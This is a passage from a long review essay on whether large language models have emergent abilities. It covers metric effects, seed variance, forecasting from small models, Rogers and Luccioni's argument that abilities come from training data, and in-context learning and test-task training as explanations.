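Du and colleagues looked for abilities whose onset does not depend on the metric. In their experiment, models of three sizes stayed near chance on MMLU and GSM8K until their pretraining loss fell below about 2.2. The threshold was about the same for a Chinese exam called C-Eval and a Chinese version of GSM8K. On the other eight benchmarks, which included general-knowledge questions and reading comprehension, scores improved steadily from the start.

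They then rescored MMLU and C-Eval with two continuous metrics, the probability that the model gave to the correct option and the Brier score. The threshold stayed at a loss of 2.2. Above that loss, the models gave the correct option no more probability than guessing would, and the Brier score fell but not below 0.75. On average, the small models had no usable information about which option was right, so they were not improving unnoticed.

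This contradicts the claim that continuous metrics turn every jump into a smooth rise, but it supports a weaker kind of emergence than the one in the famous charts. The curves bend at the threshold, and scores then climb gradually. Du and colleagues also applied continuous metrics only to the two multiple-choice exams. They scored GSM8K by exact match, and since its solutions take several steps, $p^L$ could still account for the flat part of that curve. The figure of 2.2 depends on their training data and how they split text into tokens, so other developers can't use it as a warning threshold for their own models.

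They attribute the threshold to the four benchmarks being harder than the rest. Small models might instead fail MMLU because they have not learned how multiple-choice questions work, but that seems less likely to be the full explanation in their experiment, because scores improved steadily on the reading test RACE, which also consists of multiple-choice exam questions with worked examples in the prompt.

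### Why multiple-choice scores resist prediction

A year after the *Mirage* paper, Schaeffer reached a less clear-cut conclusion with a different group. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) examined five model families on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks. For each question, they followed the steps that turn a model's probabilities into a score and checked how closely the result of each step tracked the amount of computation used in training.

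The calculation starts with the logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the correct answer, out of everything it might write next. On ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, the correlation between this quantity and computation was above 0.75 for about 90% of the questions. The next step keeps only the listed options and rescales their probabilities to add up to 1, which reduced the share of questions with so strong a correlation to about 40%. Converting the result to accuracy weakened the relationship further.

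Multiple-choice accuracy is hard to predict because it depends on the probabilities of the wrong options as well as the right one. Suppose a model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.4 on a question with four options. It answers correctly if it spreads the other 0.6 evenly, giving each wrong option 0.2, but incorrectly if it puts all 0.6 on one of them. To predict the score, a forecaster must know how the probability of every wrong option changes with scale. Those probabilities can vary by several orders of magnitude for the same probability on the right answer, and averaging over many questions doesn't cancel the effect.

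In the *Mirage* paper, LaMDA's jumps disappeared under the Brier score, a continuous metric. But in 2024 Schaeffer and colleagues found that scores without jumps can still be hard to forecast. The Brier score does little to restore predictability because it also depends on the probabilities the model assigns to the incorrect answer choices.

### Differences between training runs

Almost every chart in this dispute shows one training run per model size, because large runs are expensive. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) asked what would happen if researchers repeated each run many times with different random seeds. A seed is a number that fixes the random choices in training, such as the network's starting weights and the order of its data.

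In one experiment, researchers trained small networks to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40 digits, using 200 random seeds for each network size. At many sizes the results fell into two clusters, with some runs handling the longer sums well and others failing. If only one network had been trained per size, the curve would have jumped where successive networks came from different clusters and looked smooth where they came from the same one.

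As the networks grew, the most common result switched abruptly from failure to success, but the proportion of successful runs rose fairly gradually, except that no network with fewer than three layers succeeded. Three layers was therefore a real minimum, but it was well below the size at which most runs succeeded. A chart with one run per size would probably have shown too high a minimum.

Zhao and colleagues repeated the analysis with a continuous measure, the highest loss on any token of the answer, and the runs still separated into two groups, so harsh scoring did not create the clusters. They regard this as evidence against both camps. Individual models either learn the method for long sums or don't, and this split remains under continuous metrics, but the ability does not switch on at a single size.

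They found similar clusters on MMLU, though this experiment is less informative about knowledge. Training full models 80 times would have taken too much compute, so they took an existing model with half a billion parameters, randomised its last attention layer and output layer, and trained it further on news articles mixed with exam questions. When exam questions made up 10% of the mix, some runs scored near 0% and others scored at or above the 25% expected from guessing. A model that scores 0% isn't producing valid answers at all, so the runs differed largely in whether the model had relearned the multiple-choice format. A version with 1.5 billion parameters relearned it consistently.

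*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) challenges the premise of the $p^L$ argument. The study used Pythia, a family of open models whose developers released many intermediate versions from training, in sizes from 14 to 410 million parameters with ten seeds each. One task was to continue a repeated sequence of digits, where success meant predicting a single token. With $L$ equal to 1, $p^L$ equals $p$, so the argument predicts no jump. But $p$ stayed very low for much of training and then rose sharply between one saved version and the next.

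The timing of the jump varied from seed to seed. Larger models made the jump earlier on average, and some smaller ones never made it. The jump coincided with a change in the models' attention heads, the components that determine which earlier tokens the network draws on. Some heads had learned to attend to the previous token and others to copy from an earlier occurrence. When the researchers copied the attention patterns of 16 heads into the version saved just before the jump, that version recovered most of the ability.

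These jumps happened during training, on single prompts, in models far smaller than GPT-3, so they don't show that the 2022 charts were right. But they support Ganguli and colleagues' suggestion that a particular skill can change abruptly while the overall loss falls smoothly. Baherwani and colleagues designed an artificial task to isolate this effect, and the loss on each part of the answer dropped suddenly, at a different time from the others.

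### Forecasting abilities from smaller models

Since 2023, researchers have become better at making the forecasts that Wei lacked, but only under favourable conditions. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) describes how accuracy often follows a simple power law in training computation in controlled settings, but frequently departs from it in realistic ones. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) cite an earlier estimate that as few as 39% of benchmark tasks scale reliably.

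Some of the irregularity may come from tuning the small models too little. Lourie and colleagues found that models with a few million parameters are very sensitive to training settings such as the learning rate. When they tried only 4 combinations of settings at each size, they could see no scaling law for the loss. With 64 the law was visible, and with 256 it was accurate. Larger models are much less sensitive, so a researcher who gives every size the same modest amount of tuning will underestimate how well the small ones can perform.

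Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, came closer to what Wei had asked for. They give a model a solution written by an expert, either a person or a stronger model, and measure how well the model being tested predicts each token, for instance by checking whether the expert's next token is among its top five guesses. A model that can't yet solve a problem may still get better at predicting the steps of a correct solution, so this measure can improve while the benchmark score stays at chance.

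Patel and colleagues used the first 80,000 training steps of a model with 7 billion parameters to forecast its accuracy on ten benchmarks at step 1.4 million, about 18 times further on. Their typical error was 2.4 percentage points, compared with 5.9 for forecasts from loss and 5.5 for forecasts from computation. But while they were off by 0.1 points on MMLU, they were off by 6.9 on a set of elementary science questions, where the forecast from computation was almost exact. They forecast one model's later performance from its own early training, not a large model's performance from small ones. Several of the ten benchmarks, such as the common-sense test HellaSwag, are among those on which Du and colleagues saw steady improvement from the start.

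An abrupt change can also be predictable. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) reports an experiment on 30 small language models that differed only in their seeds. Each learned at a different moment to continue sequences that had appeared earlier in the text. Before that, each formed an attention head that attends to the previous token, which the later skill depends on. The time at which this head formed almost perfectly predicted the order in which the models acquired the skill (rank correlation 0.977), typically 975 steps in advance, or about 15% of training. The method requires researchers to know beforehand which internal component an ability depends on, and nobody knows this for most abilities of large models.

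### What a smooth curve leaves open

As in the example of the island calendar, the shape of a curve doesn't show where an ability came from. In the $p^L$ argument, $p$ rises with the size of the model, but the formula doesn't explain why. In the image experiments, the autoencoders suddenly succeeded on photographs much like the ones they had trained on, so the jump wasn't evidence of a new ability. Rogers and Luccioni call the argument from metrics convincing, but their main objection to emergent abilities doesn't depend on it. Even if a skill improved by one point with every model, they would ask whether the training data already contained enough to teach it.

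## Anna Rogers's case that abilities may be learned from similar data

Rogers and Luccioni mainly object to the idea that a model can do things that nothing in its training data taught it. They argue that nobody has shown such an ability to exist and that, when they wrote in 2024, nobody had a method for showing it. They do not argue that models lack such abilities.

### The argument in six steps

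Rogers and Luccioni do not number their steps, but the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The claim that models have emergent abilities is most interesting if it means that a model can do something without having seen training data for it.
2. To establish this, researchers would have to show that the training data contained nothing that could have been the basis for the model's answers.
3. The developers of commercial models such as ChatGPT keep their training data secret, so outsiders cannot check.
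4. Some models have training data that anyone can inspect, but this isn't enough. Researchers could search the data for copies of a test question, but they had no method for relating a particular answer to the amount and kinds of supporting text.
5. The existence of such abilities is therefore only a hypothesis, "if not wishful thinking".
6. Until someone produces the evidence, learning from the training data is the better explanation for high scores.

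The fifth step follows from the second, third and fourth. The sixth is a further claim about which explanation is more likely, so it needs separate support, and Rogers and Luccioni cite several studies. Liang and colleagues (2022) evaluated 30 models and found that the more accurate ones were also more likely to reproduce copyrighted text. This is weak support, since a model that predicts text better will probably both be more accurate and reproduce more copyrighted text. Liu and colleagues (2023) found that ChatGPT and GPT-4 did better on old benchmarks than on newly released ones, which could mean that the models had seen the old ones, or that the new ones were harder.

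Stronger evidence comes from McCoy and colleagues (2023), who found that models' performance depends on how probable the right answer is as a piece of web text. Decoding a secret message takes the same steps whether the message is a common phrase or an odd one, so a model that had fully learned the procedure should do equally well on both. The finding suggests that models rely on familiar text even where a general method would work better, but it doesn't show that every success comes from familiar text.

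### Blending patterns seen separately

Sceptics of emergent abilities need to explain how a model can often answer a question that nobody has asked before. One explanation is interpolation, which in mathematics means estimating a value between known ones, such as guessing the temperature at one o'clock from the temperatures at noon and two. Under this explanation, a model may have seen each pattern that a task requires in a different document, and may answer by blending them. It could then correctly answer a test question that was missing from its training data without having any new ability.

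Rogers and Luccioni accept that a model can generalise within an area that its data cover well, and give fluent grammar as an example. This is close to interpolation, though they don't use that word in their argument.

A chess game in Rogers (2025) illustrates the argument. ChatGPT played black against Stockfish, a very strong chess program. Most chess games depart from every recorded game within a couple of dozen moves, so a model can't get through a whole game by copying. Many of ChatGPT's moves were illegal, so it had not reliably learned the rules either. One would expect a model that blends the transcripts it has read to play this way, making moves that look right for the kind of position but are sometimes impossible. But a network trained on transcripts can learn to do more than blend them. OthelloGPT was trained only on lists of moves and still formed a representation of the board.

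Bubeck and colleagues (2023), in *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, reported that GPT-4 could draw a unicorn in TikZ, a language for describing diagrams in code. To rule out copying, they suggested altering the code slightly and asking GPT-4 to fix or improve it. Rogers (2023), in *A Sanity Check on Emergent Properties*, objects that this doesn't rule out learning from similar data. A model that had read TikZ code for other animals and many descriptions of unicorns might combine the two, and it could probably also repair an altered drawing. The test is therefore good evidence against copying but poor evidence against this kind of combination. One could still argue that turning a verbal description into a coherent drawing is an ability in its own right, even if the model had read about both unicorns and TikZ.

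Rogers also takes an example from Wei's list of emergent abilities, a task involving Swahili and English proverbs. It is one of eight tasks on the list where performance first rose above chance with the 137-billion-parameter LaMDA. Rogers (2024), in *Large Language Models and Factuality*, asks whether we expect this task not to depend on the training data. It surely does, because nobody can work out Swahili from first principles. A model that understands a Swahili proverb must have read some Swahili, even if it never saw that proverb next to an English one.

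But the proverbs are the easiest case for Rogers. The same eight tasks include sorting words, where someone who reads English can learn nearly everything they need for the task from the prompt. The tasks on which GPT-3 was the first to succeed include logical deduction and physical intuition, and it is hard to say what the relevant training text for those would look like.

Interpolation can also be the wrong explanation for a skill that clearly came from the training data. *Against LLM reductionism*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites evidence that small networks trained on modular addition can learn fully general algorithms. In modular addition, numbers wrap around as they do on a twelve-hour clock, where 7 + 4 is 11 and 7 + 6 is 1. Averaging those two answers to find 7 + 5 would give 6, but the right answer is 12. A network that solves unseen sums with a general algorithm is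 not interpolating between nearby examples, even though it was trained only on very similar sums.

Rogers and Luccioni would be right about where that network's ability came from, but it would be wrong to say that the network merely interpolates. These small networks learned only addition, so the result doesn't show that large language models work the same way. According to the post, models often do rely on rote memory or shallow patterns. Still, the result shows that an ability can be learned from similar data without being mere interpolation, so evidence of the first is not enough to establish the second.

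### Why newly written questions may not be new

Contamination is the presence of test questions, or close equivalents, in the training data. Rogers and Luccioni argue that writing new questions isn't enough to avoid it, because a new question may closely resemble one that the model has seen. They cite Lewis and colleagues (2021), who examined three popular question-answering benchmarks and found that about 30% of the test questions had near-duplicates in the training data. If near-duplicates are that common in datasets that are tiny by the standards of language models, they will be very hard to exclude from trillions of tokens of web text.

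Failing to find a question on the web doesn't prove that it was absent from the training data either, because companies may train on text that was never public. Until spring 2023, OpenAI's default policy allowed it to train on what customers sent to its models through its programming interface. Rogers and Luccioni point out that thousands of researchers had spent the previous year sending OpenAI their trickiest test cases, which could therefore be in the next model's training data.

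Their most striking example is theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe and want. In a typical test, a boy puts chocolate in a drawer and leaves the room, and his sister moves it to a cupboard. The question is where he will look for it when he comes back. Bubeck and colleagues wrote new test cases, checked them against public web data, tried variations, and concluded that GPT-4 had a very advanced theory of mind. At least two other studies in 2023 reached the opposite conclusion.

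In her 2023 slides, Rogers treats this as a problem of heuristics, or shortcuts that work without any general understanding. A model that always names the place where the character first put the object would get the chocolate story right, along with new stories that have the same plot. Experimenters can test for this shortcut by writing stories in which it gives the wrong answer. For instance, the boy might watch through a window as his sister moves the chocolate. If a model also gets those stories right, that is evidence that it isn't using the shortcut, but it may still have read similar stories.

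Ouyang and colleagues (2022) at OpenAI reported that training models to follow instructions also helped with tasks left out of that training, such as following instructions in languages other than English and answering questions about code. Rogers calls the evidence for generalisation to new tasks "inconclusive at best". A task left out of instruction tuning may still appear in the pretraining data, since the web has plenty of text in other languages and discussion of code. She suggests that researchers ask whether a model generalises to some particular thing, instead of whether it generalises. To answer that, they have to say what the model was trained on and how the new task differs from it.

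### What researchers believe

Most of the 220 people in Rogers's survey equated emergence with generalisation and did not believe that language models have emergent properties. In July 2024, Rogers wrote on Bluesky that the most common sense of the term in her polls was "properties not backed by training data". She added that this sense makes the most headlines and has the least evidence.

The survey supports the first step of her argument, because it shows that many researchers understand emergence in the sense she argues against, but it can't support the last step, since the majority could be wrong about what models do. It is also unclear how strong a claim the majority was rejecting. Every language model generalises in the weak sense that it can handle sentences nobody has written before, so the respondents who did not believe in emergence were presumably rejecting a stronger kind of generalisation.

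A separate survey suggests that opinion on the stronger sense was more evenly divided. *Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models* (Højer, Jakobsen et al., 2025), which Rogers co-wrote, reports 303 complete responses collected between November 2024 and January 2025. It defines generalisation as success with new types of data and situations. About 86% of respondents considered generalisation part of intelligence, and 54% said that the models of the time lacked it. The respondents were volunteers, mostly academics in Europe and North America, and they were judging models that developers have since replaced several times.

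### Who has to prove what

It seems reasonable to expect evidence from people who claim that emergent abilities exist, especially when they use that claim to support a larger one. Rogers gave talks on the subject partly in response to warnings that such properties could make AI a threat to humanity. We know that language models learn from their training data, so explaining the abilities as learned requires no new mechanism.

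But "the model learned this from similar text" is also a factual claim, since it implies that the text exists and that the model's answer depended on it. For most of the 137 abilities on Wei's list, nobody had looked for the text. Without a method for checking, one side can't show that there was no supporting evidence, and the other can't show that there was enough. The sixth step therefore gives a reasonable first guess about a particular ability, but someone would still have to check it.

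The training data may also explain less than this default assumes. In *Position Paper*, Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024) argue that some useful qualities of language models don't follow from good statistical generalisation and need a separate explanation. One of their case studies looks at how models extend a rule beyond their training examples. The training data don't determine how a model will do this, so two models could fit the same text equally well but continue an unfamiliar pattern differently. If one continues it correctly, the network's design or the way it was trained must be part of the explanation. Rogers and Luccioni could accept this and still insist that the ability depended on the data.

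The burden of proof also depends on what the claim is for. A scientist who says that a model has gone beyond its data should have to show it, but a developer deciding whether a model is safe to release would be unwise to assume that it can do only what they know to be in the data. Ganguli and colleagues pointed out that a harmful ability can go unnoticed until someone tries the right prompt. That ability does the same harm whether or not the model learned it from a web page the developer overlooked.

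Rogers and Luccioni also worry that talk of emergence encourages developers to think they can't, or needn't, specify where a model is safe to use. Developers might then deploy models with groups of people, or in languages, for which nobody has tested them properly.

### Whether any result could refute the argument

If a model solves a newly invented puzzle, a defender of Rogers and Luccioni can reply that the training data must contain something similar, and nobody can prove otherwise if the data are secret. Even with open data, the second step of the argument is very hard to satisfy as it stands. Almost any text contributes something to an answer, if only the meanings of the words, and Rogers and Luccioni don't limit how distant a text can be and still count as the basis of the answer.

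The best reply is that Rogers and her coauthor were judging the state of the evidence, and one good study could overturn their conclusion. They ask for such studies, and their recommendations include new methods for linking a model's outputs to possible evidence in its training data. In November 2024, Rogers was recruiting researchers for a large project on tracing outputs to their sources. Others have since searched open training data in more detail than was possible when she and her coauthor wrote.

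That reply works for the claim that nobody has shown an emergent ability. But the claim that similar data explain a particular success can be tested only if someone decides in advance what counts as similar. An experimenter can then search an open dataset for text that counts, or train a model with all such text removed. If a model trained without it still has the ability, data of that kind cannot explain it. Rogers is aware of the problem, since she asks how much French would have to be missing before we called GPT-3's translation emergent, but she offers the question for discussion and doesn't propose an answer.

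Another of Rogers's claims is easier to refute. In her 2024 slides, she responds to people who define emergence by unpredictability. She says a model's performance is predictable if and only if the model has enough capacity and its training data are known to overlap with the test. An accurate forecast for a task would be a counterexample if nobody knew how much the task overlapped with the training data. Researchers could test the claim with forecasts like those of Patel and colleagues if they also measured the overlap for each benchmark.

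### A standard that Wei and colleagues did not set

Wei and colleagues could fairly object that the argument holds them to a standard they never adopted. Their criterion for few-shot tasks, quoted in *Emergence*, compares scores with chance at different scales, regardless of what the training data contains. They also count the size of the training dataset as part of scale. If a larger model can match Swahili proverbs because its developers gave it more Swahili, the ability still meets their definition, so finding the proverbs in LaMDA's training data would not refute them.

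Rogers responds that if an ability found only in large models comes from the training data, we should expect it, because models with more capacity can learn more. If it doesn't, then anyone who attributes the ability to size is also claiming that the data to learn it from was missing, and has to defend that claim. The first part of this argument is incomplete, because we can know that larger models learn more without knowing which tasks they will learn or at what size, which is what Wei and colleagues said they couldn't predict.

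The criticism is stronger against the conclusions people draw from the 2022 paper. Wei has said that emergent abilities are interesting partly because nobody explicitly trained the models for them. If most researchers take "emergent" to mean "generalising beyond the data", many will read a list of 137 emergent abilities as evidence of such generalisation, although the list was compiled from scores and model sizes.

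Rogers and Luccioni consider two interpretations of "not explicitly trained", that the model saw no data for the task or that the developers didn't know about the data. They pass over a third, that the model's only training task was to predict the next token. Developers might know that the web contains worked sums and still be impressed that a model trained this way learns to add. This seems close to what Bommasani and colleagues meant by behaviour that is induced rather than constructed. It is a modest sense, since it covers almost everything a language model can do besides predicting tokens. Still, before GPT-3 it was not obvious that one training task would produce so many usable skills, and finding the relevant text in the data would not make that less interesting.

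### Whether people would pass

A further objection is that human abilities would fail the same test. A child who says a sentence nobody has said before learned its words and grammar from other people, and a mathematician who proves a new theorem has read many proofs. If an ability counts as emergent only when nothing in a person's experience could have supported it, hardly anything people learn to do would count, and it would be odd to criticise language models for failing the test too.

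Rogers and Luccioni could reply that they never claimed people have emergent abilities in this sense. The standard comes from a claim about models, and if nothing could meet it, people should stop making the claim. That reply is fair, but in making it they would concede that a model could fall short of the standard and still be as original as a person.

They could also point out that a teacher usually knows roughly what a pupil has studied, and can set a problem unlike any in the textbook. Nobody knows the training data of a model such as Llama 3.1 that well, because it trained on over 15 trillion tokens. A person reading 300 words a minute without sleeping would need more than 60,000 years to read them. A correct answer from the pupil is therefore better evidence of generalisation than the same answer from the model, even if both arrived at it in the same way.

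Rogers's 2023 slides include a standard that would be fairer to both, taken from work on reading comprehension by Ray Choudhury, Rogers and Augenstein (2022). They consider a system competent at some aspect of reading if it finds the right information, mainly by relying on what a competent human reader would consider relevant, and keeps doing so when the texts change in ways that wouldn't trouble such a reader. People can pass this test, and a model could too. Nobody would have to prove that the training data lacked something, but researchers would need a way to find out what information the model relied on.

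### "Not shown" and "shown to be false"

In the abstract of a University of Cambridge talk, *A sanity check on emergent properties*, Rogers argues that "we have not in fact established the existence" of generalisation beyond training data. Rogers and Luccioni introduce emergence as one of five common claims about language models, and write that they are not calling these claims completely false. Rogers says researchers may work from hypotheses and assumptions as long as they state them as such.

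The Communications of the ACM blog post *Why there are no emergent properties in Large Language Models* goes further and denies that such properties exist. It mainly argues against the idea of a critical size beyond which models behave unexpectedly. But even if there is no critical size, a model could still have abilities that its data didn't teach, since those abilities could improve gradually as models grow. Showing that models have no such abilities would require tracing their successes to supporting text, or showing that they fail when that text is removed from the training data.

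Rogers and Luccioni come close to a stronger claim themselves when they write, in a passage on scale, that "computation can only take us as far as the data goes". They argue that new knowledge for language models has to come from sources that people created, whereas chess and Go programs could get it in other ways. The lack of a method for searching training data does not support this claim about the limits of language models. The claim would be false if developers found a way for language models to learn from their own attempts at problems, with a computer checking the answers.

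## The case that prompts and task training bring out what was already learned

A model can learn enough in pretraining to answer a question and still get it wrong. It may fail to identify the task from the prompt, or it may have had little training on multiple-choice questions. Several groups of researchers think this explains many reported emergent abilities. In their view, examples in the prompt, instruction tuning or training on similar questions allow the model to use what it already learned. A jump in scores would then show the size at which models begin to use what they learned in the way the test requires.

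This view fits Rogers's argument that abilities come from the training data, but it is easier to test because experimenters can add or remove the prompt examples and the tuning without seeing the pretraining data.

### Models without examples or instruction tuning

Lu, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2024), in *Are Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models just In-Context Learning?*, ran over 1,000 experiments to separate what models can do unaided from what they can do with worked examples or instruction tuning. An early version of the study covered 18 models, with 60 million to 175 billion parameters, and 22 tasks, 14 of which earlier work had called emergent. To test models unaided, the researchers gave base models, which have been pretrained but not instruction-tuned, questions without worked examples. Instruction-tuned models that saw examples showed the familiar jumps in performance, but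 base models without examples mostly did not, and only 2 of the 14 tasks still looked emergent.

Lu and colleagues conclude that the supposed emergent abilities come from in-context learning, memory and knowledge of language, and that reasoning does not emerge. The ability of instruction-tuned models to solve many tasks without seeing any examples seems to contradict this. On the project's web page, Lu and colleagues attribute that ability to implicit in-context learning, in which instruction tuning teaches a model to convert an instruction into the form that in-context learning needs. In their deliberately naive illustration, a user asks for 920214 × 2939, and the model treats the question as if several worked multiplications came before it. They don't claim that models literally do this, and they leave the real mechanism to future work.

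One test of whether instruction-tuned models rely on in-context learning compared Flan-T5, an instruction-tuned model given no examples, with a GPT model that was given examples but had no instruction tuning. If both rely on in-context learning, they should succeed on many of the same tasks, and they did. This is fairly weak evidence, because some tasks are easier than others, and two models would tend to succeed on the easy ones even if they worked in different ways.

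A follow-up has a similar weakness. In *The Inherent Limits of Pretrained LLMs*, Bigoulaeva, Tayyar Madabushi and Gurevych (2025) instruction-tuned 90 models, starting from 7- or 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 and Mistral. The tuned models' scores correlated significantly with those of their base versions when the base versions were given examples in the prompt. The researchers suggest that pretraining data therefore limits what tuned models can do. But they did not examine the pretraining data, and a correlation between scores doesn't show where the limit is.

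Removing the help can also hide an ability that a model has. A base model given a bare question may respond with more questions, as the early GPT model did when someone asked it about the moon landing. It then scores zero whether or not it could have worked out the answer. Lu and colleagues used a lenient scoring method that accepts correct answers in different words, but this doesn't help when the model never attempts an answer.

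A test with solved examples measures only what a model can do when it is shown what to do, but the examples don't contain the answer to the new question. If a model solves a new logic puzzle after seeing three solved ones, it produced the new solution itself, and calling this in-context learning doesn't tell us whether the model was reasoning.

### Whether the finding is reassuring

Lu and colleagues write that developers can deploy these models without worrying about hidden dangerous abilities, though they still expect people to misuse them, for instance to spread misinformation. Some readers concluded instead that if a good prompt is enough to bring out an ability, existing models may have many abilities that nobody has tried to bring out yet.

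One of the researchers answered that in-context learning improves predictably with scale, so it gives no reason to expect unknowable abilities such as deception or planning. But the researchers themselves explain the jumps by saying that in-context learning improves until it is strong enough for a particular task. We can know that it is improving without knowing which tasks it will make possible next. Ganguli and colleagues had described the same gap between predictable loss and unpredictable abilities.

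When asked whether they had tested ChatGPT, Lu and colleagues replied that they had tested text-davinci-003, which they describe as the same model without the chat. They could not test GPT-4 because OpenAI had not released its base version. They still expected their findings to hold for GPT-4, since it also makes things up and contradicts itself when it reasons in steps. This is weak evidence, because people who can reason do both too.

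### Context-directed extrapolation

*Neither Stochastic Parroting nor AGI* (Tayyar Madabushi, Torgbi and Bonial, 2025) develops this view into a general account of how language models solve tasks. It begins with the prompt "1 + 3 = 5; 7 + 12 = 20; 8 + 3 =". A large model answers 12, because each example adds an extra 1 to the sum. The most common continuation of "8 + 3 =" on the web is surely 11, so the model isn't repeating the most likely text.

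On their account, the training data supply what they call priors, which here include how to add and what a list of sums looks like. The examples tell the model which priors to use and how to adapt them. They call the process context-directed extrapolation, and in instruction-tuned models an instruction can do the job of the examples. The account makes different predictions from both copying and general reasoning:

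| Test | If the model copies | If it extrapolates from context | If it reasons generally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sums with an altered rule, shown by examples | Ordinary sums | Altered sums | Altered sums |
| Film reviews with "positive" and "negative" swapped in the examples | Ordinary labels | Swapped labels | Swapped labels |
| A familiar puzzle with its terms replaced by unrelated words | Failure | A large drop | Little or no drop |

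The evidence against copying is good. Models can follow swapped labels, and they can sort reviews into "Foo" and "Bar" if the examples use those labels.

Tayyar Madabushi and colleagues take their evidence against general reasoning from other groups' tests. One uses Blocksworld, in which a planner must rearrange coloured blocks using a few permitted moves. People solved 78% of the problems, and GPT-4 solved 35.6% at best. When the experimenters replaced terms such as "blue block" with unrelated words, GPT-4 solved none of the problems without an example and 2% with one. The structure of the problems had not changed, so a planner that understood it should have lost much less. In other tests, models did worse when arithmetic switched to base 9, though they stayed above chance. This is roughly what one would expect if models can adapt what they know to a limited extent.

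Like Rogers and Luccioni's argument, the account is hard to refute because a defender can attribute any success to relevant priors. Tayyar Madabushi and colleagues do say that priors should be scarce for counterfactual versions of familiar tasks, but they don't measure how much relevant text the models' training data contained.

They also assume an answer to a disputed question when they use "extrapolation" in the mathematical sense of estimating values outside the range of known data. None of these tests shows that the new cases lay outside the range of the training data. Someone who thinks models interpolate could describe the altered sums as a blend of addition and "one more", both of which are common on the web.

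### Whether in-context learning is itself new

If in-context learning explains the other abilities, the remaining question may be how in-context learning itself arises. Some evidence suggests that other abilities depend on it. Berti and colleagues describe a study in which researchers continued a model's pretraining in a new language. When the switch was abrupt, in-context learning almost disappeared within 2,000 training steps. The model still learned to predict the new language, but it did not develop abilities on other tasks.

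Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022), in *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, asked what in the training data produces in-context learning. They trained small transformers, the type of network behind GPT-3, on handwritten characters from many alphabets. Each training sequence had eight images, each followed by a numeric label, then a ninth image whose label the network had to predict. A character kept the same label throughout training, so the network could succeed by memorising labels. In some sequences, called bursty, the ninth character had already appeared three times, so the network could also look back and copy the label.

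The researchers tested the network on characters it had never seen. They showed it four drawings of each of two characters, with one character randomly labelled 0 and the other 1, and asked it to label another drawing. Memorised labels were useless, and guessing would be right half the time.

In-context learning appeared only when many of the training sequences were bursty and there were many different characters, each rare. It grew stronger as the number of characters rose from 100 to 1,600, and stronger still when a character could have different labels in different sequences. In most of these experiments, networks either learned from context or memorised labels, but not both. They did both when a character's frequency was proportional to $1/r$, where $r$ is its rank from most to least common, so that the second most common character appeared half as often as the first. Words in natural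 languages roughly follow this pattern and are also bursty. For example, a rare name that appears once in an article will probably appear again.

The network's design also mattered. Recurrent networks, an older type that reads a sequence one item at a time, never did better than chance on the new characters, even with the same data and number of parameters.

These results partly support Rogers's argument and partly weaken it. In-context learning came from the training data, and it disappeared when the data had the wrong statistics. But the data supplied a pattern of repetition that rewarded looking back at earlier context. The new characters in the test were not in the training data, so a search for similar text would not have found them. Chan and colleagues present this as evidence against the view that models only draw on examples seen in training.

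However, the new characters appeared in a familiar arrangement, with images and labels alternating and the answer available earlier in the sequence. The labels 0 and 1 were also familiar. Rogers distinguishes between unseen tokens and unseen sequence structures. She accepts that researchers have shown in-context learning with unseen tokens, but not with unseen structures. Chan and colleagues' result is the kind she accepts, since only the characters were new.

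Language models can continue a repeated sequence even when its tokens are random, but having seen those tokens often in pretraining seems to help. According to Tayyar Madabushi and colleagues, *Illusion or Algorithm?* (Niu, Dutta and colleagues, 2025) found that models do this less well when the tokens were rare in pretraining. A fully general copying procedure would work equally well with any token.

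*Randomly Sampled Language Reasoning Problems Elucidate Limitations of In-Context Learning* (2025) comes closer to testing new structures. It tested language models on predicting the next token in artificial languages, drawn at random from a large set with simple grammars. The models did worse than n-gram models, which count what has followed the last few tokens. This supports Rogers's caution, although a model that does worse than a good counting method can still have learned something about the language from the prompt.

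### Giving every model the same practice

Developers increasingly include exam-style questions and instructions in pretraining. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, call this training on the test task. It differs from contamination because the model doesn't have to see any questions from the test. Similarly, a student who has done many past papers has an advantage over one who hasn't, even if none of the questions come up again.

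Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues examined 56 base models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters and described their scores with the formula

$$\text{accuracy} = \alpha\max(0, \log C - c_e) + \theta N + r$$

Here $C$ is the computation used in pretraining, $r$ is the score from guessing, and $c_e$ is the point at which scores begin to rise above $r$. $N$ is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for older ones, so $\theta$ is the advantage of newer models at equal computation. That advantage was about 7 percentage points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

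The researchers then trained every model on the same examples before testing it. For MMLU they used about 100,000 questions from other multiple-choice tests, and for GSM8K about 600,000 mathematics examples. After this training, the newer models had no significant advantage on either benchmark. The training also revealed hidden ability in the Pythia models. None of them had done better than chance before, but they now followed much the same trend as the Llama 2 and Qwen 1.5 models.

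Practice also moved the jump on MMLU to a lower level of computation. Before practice, the older models first scored above chance at about $10^{22}$ FLOPs, roughly the computation behind the Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters. After 64,000 practice examples, the rise began at about $6 \times 10^{20}$ FLOPs, roughly the computation behind the model with 410 million parameters. A straight line against the logarithm of computation explained 63% of the variation in scores before practice and 95% afterwards. Switching to the Brier score instead still left a sharp rise in MMLU scores between $10^{22}$ and $10^{23}$ FLOPs.

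To see whether the models lacked knowledge or practice with the format, the researchers used two benchmarks, ARC Challenge and HellaSwag, that normally don't show the model a list of options. Instead, the model's answer is the option to which it gives the highest probability as a continuation of the question. Neither benchmark showed a jump when scored this way, and newer models had no advantage. When the researchers listed the options and asked for a letter, as MMLU does, both the jump and the advantage appeared. The models and questions were the same, so the format must have been responsible. This makes it more likely that format also explains much of the MMLU threshold that Du and colleagues found, although the steady scores on their reading test still need explaining.

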